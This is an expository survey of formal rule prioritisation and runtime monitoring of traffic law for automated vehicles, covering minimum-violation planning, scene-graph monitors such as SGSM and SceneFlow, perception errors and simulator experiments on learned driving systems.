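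Suppose the 8-second wait in plan A counts as level 4 for progress on this scale, and the 3 seconds over the line in plan B count as level 2 for the lane. Plan A then has a penalty of 4 × 4 = 16 and plan B a penalty of 2, so plan B ranks higher. Any plan with a collision has a penalty of at least 32, and no collision-free plan can exceed 31, so no amount of progress can make up for a collision. *Lexicographic Descent* (2024) pursues the same goal with weights that grow further apart until a lower-priority rule can no longer outweigh a higher-priority one.

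The levels also keep trivial differences from deciding which plan is chosen. In a strict dictionary comparison, a plan with violation scores of 3.005 and 100 beats one with scores of 3.006 and 2, because it is slightly better on the top rule. With levels, the two plans would usually tie on the top rule, and the second rule would decide. However, the chosen plan may be somewhat worse on a high-ranking rule than necessary.

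Halder and colleagues tested the planner with 12 rules on 1,750 simulated traffic scenarios. It took 0.38 seconds on average to find a plan, compared with 4.9 seconds for the older rule-by-rule method, which found no plan in 51.3% of the scenarios. They implemented the older method by drawing random trajectories and discarding any that made a higher rule worse, which partly explains its failure rate. When both methods found a plan, the two plans were almost equally good. An average of 0.38 seconds is still too slow, because the car in their intersection test was supposed to replan every 0.2 seconds. They have not yet tried the planner on a real vehicle.

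### Who sets the order

The law sets some priorities between rules. In Germany, a police officer's signals override traffic lights, and traffic lights override priority signs. Emergency vehicles have their own privileges. Such provisions mostly determine which instruction a driver must follow, so exception clauses or defeasible rules can reproduce them. Traffic codes rarely specify whether crossing a solid line is worse than blocking the road. A court may later excuse a driver who broke a rule to avert a greater danger, but its decision depends on the circumstances of that case and does not yield a general ranking.

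Mehdipour and colleagues found no consensus on how far automated vehicles should follow prioritised rules, and published priority orders differ. Their example ranks staying in lane above the speed limit, while one from Xiao and colleagues ranks the two equally. Halder and colleagues put progress above staying in lane when the car has to pass a broken-down vehicle, but their list of 12 rules puts staying in lane above yielding to vehicles with priority at a junction. These papers use the orders to demonstrate algorithms and don't propose them as law. Still, few traffic lawyers would choose the 12-rule order, under which a planner would fail to yield if yielding required it to leave its lane.

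Censi and colleagues argue that engineers should not make the important choices, and one of their experiments shows why. A car is travelling at 9.5 m/s when two oncoming vehicles suddenly appear about 12 metres ahead, one in its lane and one in the opposite lane. The experiment limits braking to 3.5 m/s², so the car would need almost 13 metres to stop and cannot avoid a collision. If all collisions count equally, the car swerves into the opposite lane, where it has more room to brake and so hits at a lower speed. If avoiding collisions for which the car would be at fault takes priority, it stays in its lane and hits the vehicle there at a higher speed. A manufacturer that pays for the accidents it causes has a clear financial reason to prefer the second ranking, even though the impact is harder.

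Censi and colleagues want national or global regulation to set the priorities that concern safety and liability, after public debate. Manufacturers would then fill in the rest. In support of this division, the researchers prove that a manufacturer can rank rules that the public rulebook left unranked, merge rules of equal rank, or add new rules at the bottom without reversing any preference the public rulebook fixed. The public part could be fairly short. Their cars used about 15 rules, and they estimated that complete coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen priority groups. They considered the order of the groups open to discussion, apart from human safety at the top.

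A regulator would have to specify how to score violations as well as how to rank the rules. Censi and colleagues offer two ways to score a violation of a 45 km/h limit: the time spent above it, or that time multiplied by the greatest excess speed. Suppose one plan exceeds the limit for 10 seconds and peaks at 50 km/h, while another exceeds it for 4 seconds and peaks at 80 km/h. If only time counts, the faster plan is better, with a violation score of 4 against 10. If excess speed also counts, the slower plan is better, with 50 against 140. A manufacturer free to choose the scoring method could therefore change the car's behaviour considerably without changing the official ranking of the rules.

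### Whether a ranking licenses violations

If "keep moving" outranks "do not cross a solid line", a car has a reason to cross the line whenever something holds it up. It may then cross to pass every stopped delivery van, even though the ranking was meant for obstructions such as a broken-down van. Waymo's school-bus fault had a similar effect, since the cars repeatedly prioritized clearing the road over remaining stopped.

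Halder and colleagues use their minimum-violation planner only after two other steps fail. An ordinary planner first looks for a plan that satisfies every rule, and a repair step may then try to fix a plan that fails. This restriction is a weaker safeguard if "keep moving" is one of the rules, because waiting behind the delivery van then counts as a violation too, and the search for a fully compliant plan fails almost at once. To avoid this, the first search would have to leave out goals such as progress and punctuality, or at least allow a reasonable wait.

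Another suggestion is to require a human safety operator or an automated verifier to approve each deliberate violation. Without approval, the car carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre. This is a stronger protection, but an operator who receives hundreds of requests a day may begin to approve them by habit, and an automated verifier needs its own criteria.

Xiao and colleagues test a trajectory after the car has driven it, by searching for a better one under the same ranking. If the search finds one, the trajectory fails. For example, a car that crossed a solid line to pass the van would fail if it could have passed within its lane, even if the ranking sometimes allows crossing. Even a slightly better alternative causes a failure, and Xiao and colleagues consider adding a "provisional pass" for such cases. The search also relies on hindsight, since it uses the actual movements of all the other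 road users. The test can't detect a bad ranking, because it uses that ranking to compare trajectories.

The objection is strongest against a system that outputs only its chosen plan. If the monitor also keeps the scores, it records each crossing of the line as a violation, along with its duration and the higher-ranked rule that justified it. A regulator can then count the crossings and ask why there are so many. An exception clause leaves no such record, so exceptions are better reserved for conduct that the law permits, and a ranking is better for conduct that remains unlawful but was the least bad choice available.

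## Getting from sensor data to the terms of the law

A ranking that puts ambulances first is useful only if a program has identified the vehicle behind as an ambulance. Cameras produce pixels and lidars produce points, and this raw data doesn't label ambulances, lanes or junctions. In *SD4AS*, a University of Virginia dissertation, Toledo (2025) calls this the semantic gap between sensor data and driving rules.

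Object detection provides only part of the information needed to apply a traffic rule. One of Toledo's examples is the rule that a car must not steer left if there is a concrete barrier to its left. A perception network can put a box with coordinates around the barrier, but applying the rule requires a yes-or-no answer to whether the barrier is to the car's left. Somebody still has to decide whether a barrier 40 metres ahead and 2 metres to the side counts.

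### Receiving "priority" and computing it

LawBreaker and REDriver rely on other software to turn sensor data into the terms of the law. That software gives the monitor a true-or-false value for whether a vehicle or a pedestrian with priority is within a given number of metres. Sun and colleagues state that REDriver assumes accurate sensor data.

A ready-made variable does not show how its value was computed. In the REDriver example, a pedestrian stands 48 metres ahead of the car's starting point. The pedestrian variable is false at second 4, when the car is 23 metres away, and true at second 6, when it is 12 metres away. The variable's label gives a radius of 10 metres, which would make it false at 12 metres. The values fit the 20 metres in the red-light formula, so the label is probably a mistake. A monitor that receives only "true" could not detect this mismatch.

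A program that computes priority at a junction without signs has to find the junction, assign each vehicle to a lane, work out which lanes cross, and estimate where each driver intends to go. If there are signs, it also has to determine which sign governs which lane. Most of this information consists of relations between objects, which a list of bounding boxes does not contain.

### A traffic scene as a graph

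In *Specifying and Monitoring Safe Driving Properties with Scene Graphs* (2024), Toledo, Woodlief and colleagues compute such terms from scene graphs. In their method, Scene Graph Safety Monitoring (SGSM), a generator builds a new graph for every scene. Each node is an object with a kind, such as "lane" or "traffic light", and attributes, such as colour or speed. Each edge has a direction and a label, such as *isIn* or *controlsTrafficOf*. Another component then adds the ego vehicle's speed and latest steering and throttle commands, so that rules can refer to them.

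Two functions do most of the querying:

- **relSet(S, r)** starts from a set of nodes S, follows every edge labelled r, and returns the nodes at the other end.
- **filterByAttr(S, m, f)** keeps those nodes in S whose attribute m passes the test f.

Suppose a graph has five nodes: the ego vehicle, lanes 1 and 2, and traffic lights A and B. The ego vehicle is in lane 1. Light A is green and controls lane 1, while light B is red and controls lane 2. SGSM determines as follows whether the car faces a red light:

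| Question | Query | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which lane is the car in? | relSet({ego}, isIn) | {lane 1} |
| Which nodes are traffic lights? | filterByAttr(all nodes, kind, is traffic light) | {A, B} |
| Which of them are red? | filterByAttr({A, B}, lightState, is red) | {B} |
| Which lanes do the red lights control? | relSet({B}, controlsTrafficOf) | {lane 2} |
| Is the car in one of those lanes? | {lane 1} ∩ {lane 2} | empty |

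The atomic proposition *hasRed* is true if the last set contains at least one node. Here it is false, so the car may drive on even though a red light is visible. If the generator had mistakenly drawn the edge from B to lane 1, every object and colour in the graph would still be correct, but *hasRed* would be true.

### From propositions to a verdict

SGSM then tracks each LTLf formula with a finite automaton. The stop-line rule uses two propositions: *hasStop*, which is true while a stop line controls the car's lane, and *isStopped*. Once *hasStop* becomes true, the car must stop at least once before it becomes false again. Toledo traces a violation by TCP, a learned driving system, in the CARLA simulator:

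| Time (s) | hasStop | isStopped | State of the automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5 | false | false | No obligation |
| 21 | true | false | Car must stop |
| 22 | true | false | Car must stop |
| 23 | false | false | Violated |

At second 23 the car has passed the line without stopping. The rule is more lenient than the law, as Toledo points out. A car can satisfy the rule by stopping well before the line, and a single stop can count for two stop lines in a row.

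### Three driving systems in simulation

Toledo and colleagues monitored TCP and two other learned systems, Interfuser and LAV. In June 2022 these were the three top-ranked systems on CARLA's public leaderboard. Each drove ten routes through a simulated town. The researchers encoded nine rules based on Virginia's driving code, three of them with three different thresholds, which made 15 monitors. They counted at most one violation per monitor and route. Out of 450 possible violations, they found 188. These are some of the results, in routes out of ten:

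| Rule | Interfuser | TCP | LAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out of the opposing lane | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Do not steer right in the rightmost lane | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Do not stop without a reason | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| Leave a junction within 5 seconds | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Leave a junction within 15 seconds | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Stop at a stop line | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| **All 15 monitors (out of 150)** | **72** | **51** | **65** |

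On average, each system set off 71% of the monitors on at least one route. None of the systems came within 4 metres of a vehicle ahead while going faster than 5 m/s, so a monitor for following distance alone would have reported nothing. Missing the stop on 22 of 30 routes is a serious failing.

Other violations are weaker evidence of bad driving. Every system broke the steering rule on every route, probably because the proposition counts any steering value above zero as steering right, so a gentle right-hand bend is enough for a violation. Of the 17 stops "without a reason", Toledo found 9 unjustifiable. In 4 of the others the car was waiting behind a vehicle more than 7 metres ahead, and in 4 a traffic light was just changing from red. Rakow, Gil Gasiola and colleagues (2025) observe in *From data-compliance to model-introspection* that monitoring frameworks rarely guarantee that a formal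 rule matches the legal meaning. With scene graphs, part of that problem lies in small definitions such as "steering right".

The experiment built its graphs from the simulator's internal state, so it did not test perception. The graphs included pedestrians whom a lorry would have hidden from any real camera. Building a graph took 288 milliseconds on average and checking all the rules took 67, so the monitor ran twice per second. At 50 km/h, a car covers 7 metres between two checks. Toledo considers this rate sufficient for lane changes and junction crossings, which last several seconds.

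### Drawing the rule as a graph

*Abstract Scene Graphs* proposes drawing rules as small graphs so that people who cannot read a query language can discuss them. One such graph connects the ego vehicle to an obstacle with speed zero and limits the distance between them to 20 metres. A program searches the scene graph for a part with the same shape and checks the speeds and distances.

This search, called subgraph matching, is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case. According to the paper, this limits the method's use during a drive. The limit may be tolerable for small drawings. If a drawing has five nodes and the ego vehicle's place is fixed, a scene with 50 nodes allows about 5 million arrangements, and the node types exclude most of them.

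A bigger weakness is that the proof-of-concept program returns "false", meaning a violation, whenever it finds no matching object. It would therefore report a violation of a rule about obstacles both when the road is empty and when the perception software has missed an obstacle. The paper is a research preview and includes no driving experiment.

### The same method on real images

Toledo later replaced the simulator with a vision-language model, a neural network that takes images and text and answers in text. The model learned from real driving images in three public collections. Its graphs contain only vehicles, people and bicycles, with no lanes, signs or traffic lights. For each object, the graph gives a direction (left, ahead or right) and one of three distance bands.

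When the model was given ready-made boxes around the objects, its best version reached an F1 score of 0.93 and took 5.4 seconds per image. Without the boxes, the F1 score fell to 0.74 and each image still took 4.8 seconds. Both processing times are far too long for a moving car.

Toledo then used the version with boxes to monitor 199 recorded Waymo drives for three rules, such as braking when anything is within 25 metres and the car is travelling at 25 mph (40 km/h) or more. The monitor found 27 of 34 violations, with 14 of 19 for one rule, 7 of 9 for another and 6 of 6 for the third. In one missed case, the model put a vehicle about 40 metres ahead in the wrong distance band.

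The monitor also raised four false alarms, a rate of 15% across the 27 checks in which the car was fast enough for the rule to apply and did not break it. Counting all of the more than 550 checks without a violation would understate the rate, because in most of them the car was too slow for the rule to apply, so the monitor would have been right whatever the model's output.

The newest results on real recordings come from Ramdhan, Dagenais and colleagues (2026), in *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets*. They searched stored data for certain situations and did not monitor a car live, but the steps are the same: build scene graphs, write a temporal formula, and run an automaton. They used 850 recordings of 15 seconds each from Argoverse 2, a public collection. The F1 scores depended heavily on what went into the graph:

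| Graph built from | Following a vehicle within 30 m | Vehicle cutting in from the right |
|---|---|---|
| Video only | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Video, positions and speeds | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Video, positions, speeds and map | 0.61 | 0.86 |

The video-only generator assumes that every road has three lanes and that the ego vehicle is in the middle one. It also assumes that the vehicle never tilts, so a bump in the road shifts the estimated position of everything in view. Using the graphs from this generator, the program reported car-following in about 270 of the 295 recordings that contained none.

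The better scores probably overstate how well the program would work in a car on the road, because the positions, speeds and maps came with the dataset, and Ramdhan and colleagues used the same data to compute the correct answers. Some of the remaining error arose because the program often found the right moment but the wrong vehicle. If this did not count as an error, the score for car-following would rise from 0.61 to 0.80.

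They also tested the situation behind Waymo's school-bus recall, a stopped bus with its stop sign extended. Argoverse 2 has no such scene, so they added seven dashcam videos and used a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, to judge each frame. It recognised the extended sign in all seven videos but also reported an extended sign in seven recordings that had none. When the program also had to identify the right bus and cover at least half of the time the sign was out, F1 was 0.40.

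Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, avoid translating sensor data into words, which they argue requires extra learned modules that are often slow and brittle. Their formulas apply directly to embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses to represent an image. The method's results agreed well with the correct answers in robot manipulation tasks. It is less promising for traffic law, because a regulator who asks which red light the car ignored needs an answer in terms of lights and lanes.

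### How a missed object becomes a wrong verdict

The effect of a perception error depends on where the object appears in the formula. If the monitor fails to detect a red light, it misses the violation, but if it fails to detect an ambulance's emergency lights, it raises a false alarm because it doesn't apply the exception for emergency vehicles.

Such a false alarm can be dangerous. REDriver's right-turn clause, for example, requires a car to move off unless someone with priority is near. If perception misses a pedestrian, a car that is correctly waiting appears to break the rule, and a monitor that enforces the rule would try to make the car move.

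A calculation with invented numbers shows how often errors matter. A car arrives at 5,000 red lights and 5,000 green ones. It drives through every green light and through 10 red lights that its perception misses, and it stops at the rest. A monitor with its own detector misses 5% of red lights and mistakes 1% of green lights for red.

| Perception used by the monitor | Violations found (of 10) | False alarms |
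|---|---|---|
| Own detector, with errors unrelated to the car's | 9.5 | 50 |
| Own detector, which also misses half of the lights that the car missed | 5 | 50 |
| The car's own perception | 0 | 0 |

Even when the errors are unrelated, only about one alarm in six is correct. The detector is fairly accurate, but the car passes 5,000 green lights for every 10 red lights it runs. A 1% error rate on green lights therefore produces about 50 false alarms, while the violations produce at most 10 correct ones.

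The monitor's errors are usually related to the car's, because the two often share sensors or training data. The 5% miss rate does not account for this. Engineers would have to measure how often the monitor misses the lights that the car misses, and examples of such lights are rare and hard to collect.

A monitor that reads the car's own perception finds none of the ten violations. It can still detect bad decisions based on correct perception, such as those of the Waymo cars that recognised a stopped school bus and then drove past it. To detect perception faults, a monitor needs another source of information. M4PC builds its own scene graph with a separate network, but it relies on the same camera images as the car.

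Waiting for several scenes to agree reduces false alarms. If errors in successive scenes were unrelated, requiring "red" in three scenes in a row would reduce the 1% error to one in a million and raise the miss rate from 5% to 14%. In practice, the same glare or dirty lens often affects all three scenes, so the gain is smaller. Waiting also takes time, and *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (Cheng, 2023) warns that a car keeps moving between a perception error and its detection. At ten scenes per second, a car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 metres while the monitor waits for two more scenes.

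### Requirements on perception itself

A monitor can also check whether the perception output is plausible before it applies any traffic rule. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) explains that signal temporal logic cannot directly express such requirements because it works with a fixed set of signals, such as the car's speed, while a detector outputs a list of boxes whose length changes from scene to scene.

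The paper therefore introduces Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic, which combines Timed Quality Temporal Logic, an earlier temporal logic for detector output, with a logic for regions of space. A formula can then state how much two boxes should overlap. *PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that monitors requirements in the earlier logic and its spatial extensions while a detector runs, and connects it to CARLA and the robotics software ROS.

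A typical requirement would be that a pedestrian detected with high confidence in the middle of the image must not vanish in the next scene. The monitor can check this without knowing what is really on the road, so it can catch detections that flicker, but not a detector that steadily reports a red light as green, because that output is consistent.

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) presents a monitor that learns human-readable rules describing the driving conditions in which a perception component is untrustworthy. The paper acknowledges that the classifier behind the rules is often less than 100% accurate.

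### Answering "unknown"

If a monitor can detect that its measurements are uncertain, it can return the question-mark verdict instead of true or false. Earlier, that verdict meant that the trace had stopped too soon. Bollig treats both cases as limits on what an observer can know.

The red-light formula applies when the stop line is less than 2 metres ahead. If the monitor measures 1.8 metres with an error of up to 0.4, the true distance is between 1.4 and 2.2 metres, so the monitor cannot determine whether the line is within 2 metres. This uncertainty affects the verdict only if the light is red and the car is moving. If the light is green, the formula requires nothing at any distance, and if the car is already standing still, it has met the requirement.

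For numerical rules, the monitor can return a range for the margin. If a car must keep at least 33 metres from the vehicle ahead and the measured gap is between 30 and 34 metres, the margin is between −3 and +1 metres. A planner could, for example, slow the car slightly until the whole range is positive. *Monitoring of Traffic Manoeuvres with Imprecise Information* (2017) studied imprecise data for recorded motorway manoeuvres, using a spatial logic designed for lanes.

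The error rates of individual propositions also limit how often the verdict can be wrong. If a rule uses three propositions and each is wrong at most 2% of the time, the verdict for one scene is wrong at most 6% of the time, even if the errors are related. But adding the 6% for each of 20 scenes gives 120%, which is useless as a bound. A useful bound for rules that extend over time therefore requires stronger assumptions about how errors are related.

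Errors can also arise as scenes pass from the car to the monitor. Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, distinguish four kinds: an observation may be lost, altered, repeated or swapped with its neighbour. Their logic can express which requirements a monitor can still be trusted to check under each kind of error.

Whether an alarm is reliable on a connection that drops or repeats scenes depends on the rule. An alarm for "never enter the opposing lane" remains reliable, because repeating or swapping scenes makes no difference and losing one can hide a violation but cannot create one. An alarm for "never be too close in two scenes in a row" can be false, because a repeated scene can turn one brief approach into a violation, and losing the scenes between two separate approaches can make them look consecutive.

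### A red light for somebody else

The traffic-light monitor by Aniculaesei and Elhajji had to find the lights itself, using a detection network on the camera image. It then projected lidar points onto the image to measure how far away the lights were. The tests took place in AirSim, another simulator, with manual control standing in for the automated driving system. Because the monitor had to detect the lights, the tests were more realistic about perception than the SGSM experiment, but the images were still artificial, and simulator problems prevented tests in rain and fog.

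The monitor reacted fast enough in the tests. The car committed no violation in 100 approaches to a red light, at 30, 50 and 70 km/h. The monitor's slowest reaction took 65 milliseconds, in which a car at 13 m/s travels less than a metre.

They then placed the car at 27 distances between 1 and 85 metres, with one run for each, and added lights that did not apply to its lane. The monitor's trouble with neighbouring lights grew as the distance shrank:

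| Distance to the lights | Irrelevant lights treated as relevant |
|---|---|
| 20–25 m | 1–2 |
| 10–20 m | 2–3 |
| Below 10 m | 3–4 |

The network had correctly detected real lights, but the monitor failed to work out which lane each one controlled. A scene graph records this relation as the edge *controlsTrafficOf*, which SGSM received from the simulator. A car braking at 4 m/s² needs 24 metres to stop from 50 km/h, so it must decide whether to stop just where the confusion begins. From 30 km/h it needs 9 metres, so it must decide where the confusion is worst.

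The monitor also shows how a formula can change when it is implemented in code. One of its requirements is that the car must begin to brake when its distance to the stop line *equals* the minimum braking distance. Two measured numbers are almost never exactly equal, so the code tests whether one is at least as large as the other, with a tolerance. This is sensible, but it means that a review of the formula alone does not cover the rule that the car applies.

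### Sources that fail differently

An independent sensor helps most in checking whether an object is present. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021) describes a monitor that compares detected objects with lidar data and checks whether each object's past movement is plausible. On a small processor suitable for safety functions, the lidar check took 17 milliseconds on average and the plausibility check 12. The tests used CARLA and nuScenes, a collection of real recordings. The monitor is meant to run alongside a supervisor for the planner, such as RSS.

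Lidar cannot detect the colour of a traffic light, but a car can receive this information by radio from the light. Aniculaesei and Elhajji mention a system that sends cars the current phase and its timing this way. Glare and dirt do not affect the message, but it is available only at junctions with the equipment.

A monitor can use a detailed map to find out which light applies to which lane. Another system that Aniculaesei and Elhajji mention combines cameras with such a map to locate traffic lights. A map does not repeat the mistakes of the car's neural network, but it becomes outdated when workers close a lane or put up temporary lights.

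## Following the same road user through time

A scene graph can show that two cars are waiting at a junction, but not which of them arrived first. Right of way often depends on this, so the monitor has to record which car must wait for the other and apply that to the same two cars until one of them has gone. Other rules concern the same road user over several seconds. For example, a driver overtaking a bicycle must keep clear of it until it is behind the car. Monitoring about a fifth of the applicable sections of Virginia's driving code requires this kind of memory. *Scene Flow Specifications* introduces the language SceneFlow for such rules and uses a simpler one, the rule against tailgating, to explain the problem.

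### "Some vehicle" and "the same vehicle"

A crude formula against tailgating prohibits being too close to a vehicle in two scenes in a row:

> G ¬(tooClose ∧ X tooClose)

Suppose the ego vehicle is too close to a van in scene 1. It changes lanes to overtake, and in scene 2 it is too close to a car in the new lane. It has not followed either vehicle. The automaton for the formula has three states: "clear", "too close once" and "violated". It returns from "too close once" to "clear" if *tooClose* becomes false, and moves to "violated" if *tooClose* is true again.

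| Scene | Vehicle that is too close | tooClose | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | van | true | too close once |
| 2 | car | true | violated |

This verdict is wrong because the proposition is true whenever at least one vehicle is too close, and the automaton receives only "true", not which vehicle made it true. Engineers could write a separate formula for every vehicle, but they don't know in advance which vehicles the car will meet.

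SceneFlow instead puts a variable into the formula. This *symbolic entity*, written e, stays bound to the same road user, lane or junction from scene to scene:

> ¬(tooCloseTo(e) ∧ X tooCloseTo(e))

The formula must hold for every possible e. In every scene, the monitor starts a new copy of the automaton for each object that e could stand for, so the formula needs no "always". Each copy ends as soon as its verdict is certain.

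| Scene | Copy started in | e | tooCloseTo(e) | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | scene 1 | van | true | too close once |
| 1 | scene 1 | car | false | satisfied, copy ends |
| 2 | scene 1 | van | false | satisfied, copy ends |
| 2 | scene 2 | van | false | satisfied, copy ends |
| 2 | scene 2 | car | true | too close once |

No copy reaches "violated". If the ego vehicle is still too close to the car in scene 3, the last copy in the table reports a violation, and its binding identifies the car. If the ego vehicle had stayed behind the van, the first copy would have reported a violation in scene 2.

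### Quantifying over everything seen so far

For a formula φ with n symbolic entities, SceneFlow's definition is:

> for all scenes i<sub>1</sub>, …, i<sub>n</sub>, and all e<sub>1</sub> in V[i<sub>1</sub>] ∪ {⊥}, …, e<sub>n</sub> in V[i<sub>n</sub>] ∪ {⊥}: φ holds

V[i] is the set of nodes in the graph of scene i, so a variable can also stand for a vehicle that appears late in the drive. The symbol ⊥ means "undefined". A copy with an undefined variable can continue only if the missing value makes no difference, as in "false and undefined", which is false whatever the missing value is. If the monitor cannot determine any next state, it discards the copy. The formula counts as violated only if some copy reaches a state from which no continuation could satisfy the formula.

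The definition works only if objects stay in the record, so each graph must contain every node of the previous graph, even if a lorry now hides the object or the car has driven past it. The monitor also has to keep some facts about hidden objects. *Scene Flow Specifications* distinguishes static facts, such as two lanes merging, which stay valid, from dynamic facts, such as the colour of a traffic light, which the monitor has to observe again. The monitor's designer has to decide which facts are static and which are dynamic.

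The position of a hidden vehicle fits neither group well. Suppose a lorry drives in front of a car waiting at a junction and hides it. If the monitor drops the car's position, it treats the car as gone and allows the ego vehicle to go. If the monitor keeps the position, the ego vehicle may have to wait for a car that drove away behind the lorry. A hidden police officer, as in Waymo's recall, raises a similar problem, because the officer's instruction should stay in force for a while but not indefinitely. A time limit on remembered facts would be a reasonable compromise, though somebody would have to choose it.

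### The stop-sign rule

SceneFlow's full version of the first-come rule from the ambulance example applies when vehicle e<sub>1</sub> is already at junction j and vehicle e<sub>2</sub> arrives there and faces a stop sign. With slightly shortened names, it is:

> at(e<sub>1</sub>, j) ∧ ¬at(e<sub>2</sub>, j) ∧ hasStop(e<sub>2</sub>) ∧ X( at(e<sub>1</sub>, j) ∧ at(e<sub>2</sub>, j) )
>
> → X X( ( at(e<sub>2</sub>, j) ∧ ¬fullyIn(e<sub>2</sub>, j) ) U ¬at(e<sub>1</sub>, j) )

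The condition before the arrow holds when e<sub>2</sub> is not at the junction in one scene and arrives there in the next. From the third scene on, e<sub>2</sub> must stay at the junction without being fully inside it until e<sub>1</sub> is no longer at the junction. The variable j ensures that both vehicles are at the same junction.

Here a blue car is waiting when the ego vehicle arrives, and the ego vehicle then goes first:

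| Scene | Blue car | Ego vehicle | Copy with e<sub>1</sub> = blue car, e<sub>2</sub> = ego vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | at the junction | approaching a stop sign | first half of the condition holds |
| 2 | at the junction | at the junction | ego vehicle has arrived second |
| 3 | at the junction | at the junction | ego vehicle must wait |
| 4 | at the junction | fully inside | violated |

If the blue car had left by scene 4, the copy would have ended as satisfied. The copy with the roles reversed ends in scene 1 because the ego vehicle is not at the junction yet. The formula does not refer specifically to the ego vehicle, so the monitor also detects other drivers who go out of turn. The ego vehicle could then drive more cautiously.

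A companion rule covers two vehicles that reach a junction at "approximately the same time", in which case the one on the left must yield. Its formula requires that neither vehicle is at the junction in one scene and both are there in the next. The number of scenes per second therefore determines what counts as approximately the same time. At 2 scenes per second, the arrivals can be up to half a second apart, but at 20 they can be at most 0.05 seconds apart. If the car on the left arrives 0.2 seconds before the car on the right, a monitor processing 20 scenes per second gives the left car priority, although most drivers would probably call this a tie. Processing more scenes per second makes this encoding less faithful to the law unless the formula includes a tolerance in seconds.

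### How the number of copies grows

The monitor starts new copies in every scene, and a rule with three variables needs a copy for each combination of three objects. If each variable can be any node or undefined, a graph with 100 nodes has 101³ combinations, about a million per scene.

Declaring types sharply reduces the number of combinations. With two vehicle variables and one junction variable, 20 × 20 × 2 = 800 combinations remain, excluding undefined values. A declaration can also restrict a variable to objects that the sensors detect at the moment of binding. This helps on long drives, where the monitor stores far more objects than are currently in view. However, typing makes the monitor depend on correct classification. If the detector labels a cyclist as a pedestrian, the monitor creates no copy of the bicycle-overtaking rule for that cyclist.

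*Late binding* delays the choice of objects. A copy starts with all its variables undefined and splits only when its next step depends on a missing value. For example, one rule requires a vehicle to leave a junction in the lane that corresponds to its entry lane. The exit lane doesn't matter until the vehicle is inside the junction, so vehicles that never enter it produce no copies for the possible exit lanes. Copies that bind the same objects also share the results of graph queries.

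For one rule with three variables and 33 recorded drives, *Scene Flow Specifications* gives the number of automata as about 10<sup>28000</sup> without these measures and 10<sup>8</sup> with them. The first figure exaggerates the saving because it comes from a worst-case bound that multiplies the possibilities of successive scenes, as if a variable could switch to a different vehicle in every scene, which a symbolic entity must never do. The recordings have 44,455 scenes in total and at most 813 objects each, so one copy for every starting scene and combination would give at most 44,455 × 814³, or about 2.4 × 10<sup>13</sup>. The reduced figure of 10<sup>8</sup> is still smaller than that by a factor of more than 100,000.

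### Thirty runs in simulation

The researchers encoded eight Virginia rules in SceneFlow and monitored TCP, LAV and Interfuser, the three learned driving systems from the earlier scene-graph experiment, again on ten CARLA routes each. These are the violations by the ego vehicle, with those by other vehicles in brackets:

| Rule | TCP | LAV | Interfuser | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second to arrive at a stop sign waits | 16 (28) | 14 (23) | 4 (18) | 34 (69) |
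| Leave the junction in the matching lane | 2 (0) | 7 (0) | 0 (1) | 9 (1) |
| Keep clear of a bicycle when overtaking | 0 (0) | 1 (0) | 1 (0) | 2 (0) |
| Yield to the right if arriving together | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (1) | 0 (1) |

The 34 failures to yield are the main result. These systems had often missed stop lines in the earlier experiment, and a car that doesn't stop is unlikely to yield, so the two results probably reflect largely the same fault. The new rule still adds useful information because it counts only cases where another vehicle had arrived first. But the systems were not designed to follow these rules, and CARLA's ranking did not take them into account.

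The definition of being "at" a junction may also have produced some of the 34 reports, and more of the 69 for other vehicles. The researchers separately monitored three recordings that CARLA's developers had made to demonstrate particular manoeuvres, including the one with the ambulance. In a recording of a busy T-junction, the monitor reported three other vehicles for going out of turn. All three had stopped several metres behind the stop line, so they did not count as being at the junction and lost their place in the order.

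The bicycle violations reveal little about the driving systems because the researchers widened the required gap to produce them. Virginia requires a gap of at least 3 feet (0.9 metres), which the researchers encoded as 2 metres between the centres of the car and the bicycle. Every vehicle kept that distance, so the researchers increased it to 7 metres. For tailgating, they tried limits of 0.5 and 2.5 seconds. No vehicle in the study exceeded the 2.5-second limit, and the researchers consider the 0.5-second limit unreasonably strict.

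To measure speed, they monitored only the ego vehicle, which removes one variable from each rule, and allowed half a second per scene. They ran 12 versions of the eight rules on a server processor:

| | One rule after another | All rules in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| 95% of scenes finished within | 0.45 s | 0.21 s |
| Scenes that took longer than 0.5 s | 4.12% | 0.37% |
| Slowest scene | 18.31 s | 13.46 s |

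*Scene Flow Specifications* calls this suitable for real-time operation. That is generous, because at 2 scenes per second, 0.37% means one late scene every two and a quarter minutes on average, and a car at 50 km/h travels 187 metres in 13.46 seconds. The time depends on the number of objects, so delays are most likely at busy junctions, where right of way matters most. These times also exclude building the scene graph. The prototype is written in Python, so a compiled version should be much faster, but the number of objects would still have no upper limit. One proposed remedy is to check the vehicles nearest the junction first and accept that the monitor may miss a violation further back in the queue.

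All of these results rely on the simulator for both the graphs and the identities. CARLA gives each vehicle a permanent number, so the monitor could always identify each car. A real car has to do this from sensor data.

### Other logics that can refer to individuals

Before SceneFlow, first-order temporal logics already allowed formulas that quantify over objects in time, such as "for every x, it is always the case that …". *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) extends one of these logics with counting, so that a formula can refer to the fraction of scenes with a vehicle ahead, and uses it to classify recorded test drives. Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic, from *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, quantifies over the identities that a detector assigns to objects. Its monitor also works on recordings, and it too has to examine many combinations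 of objects. SceneFlow's main contribution is to connect such variables to scene graphs and make the check fast enough for most scenes during a drive.

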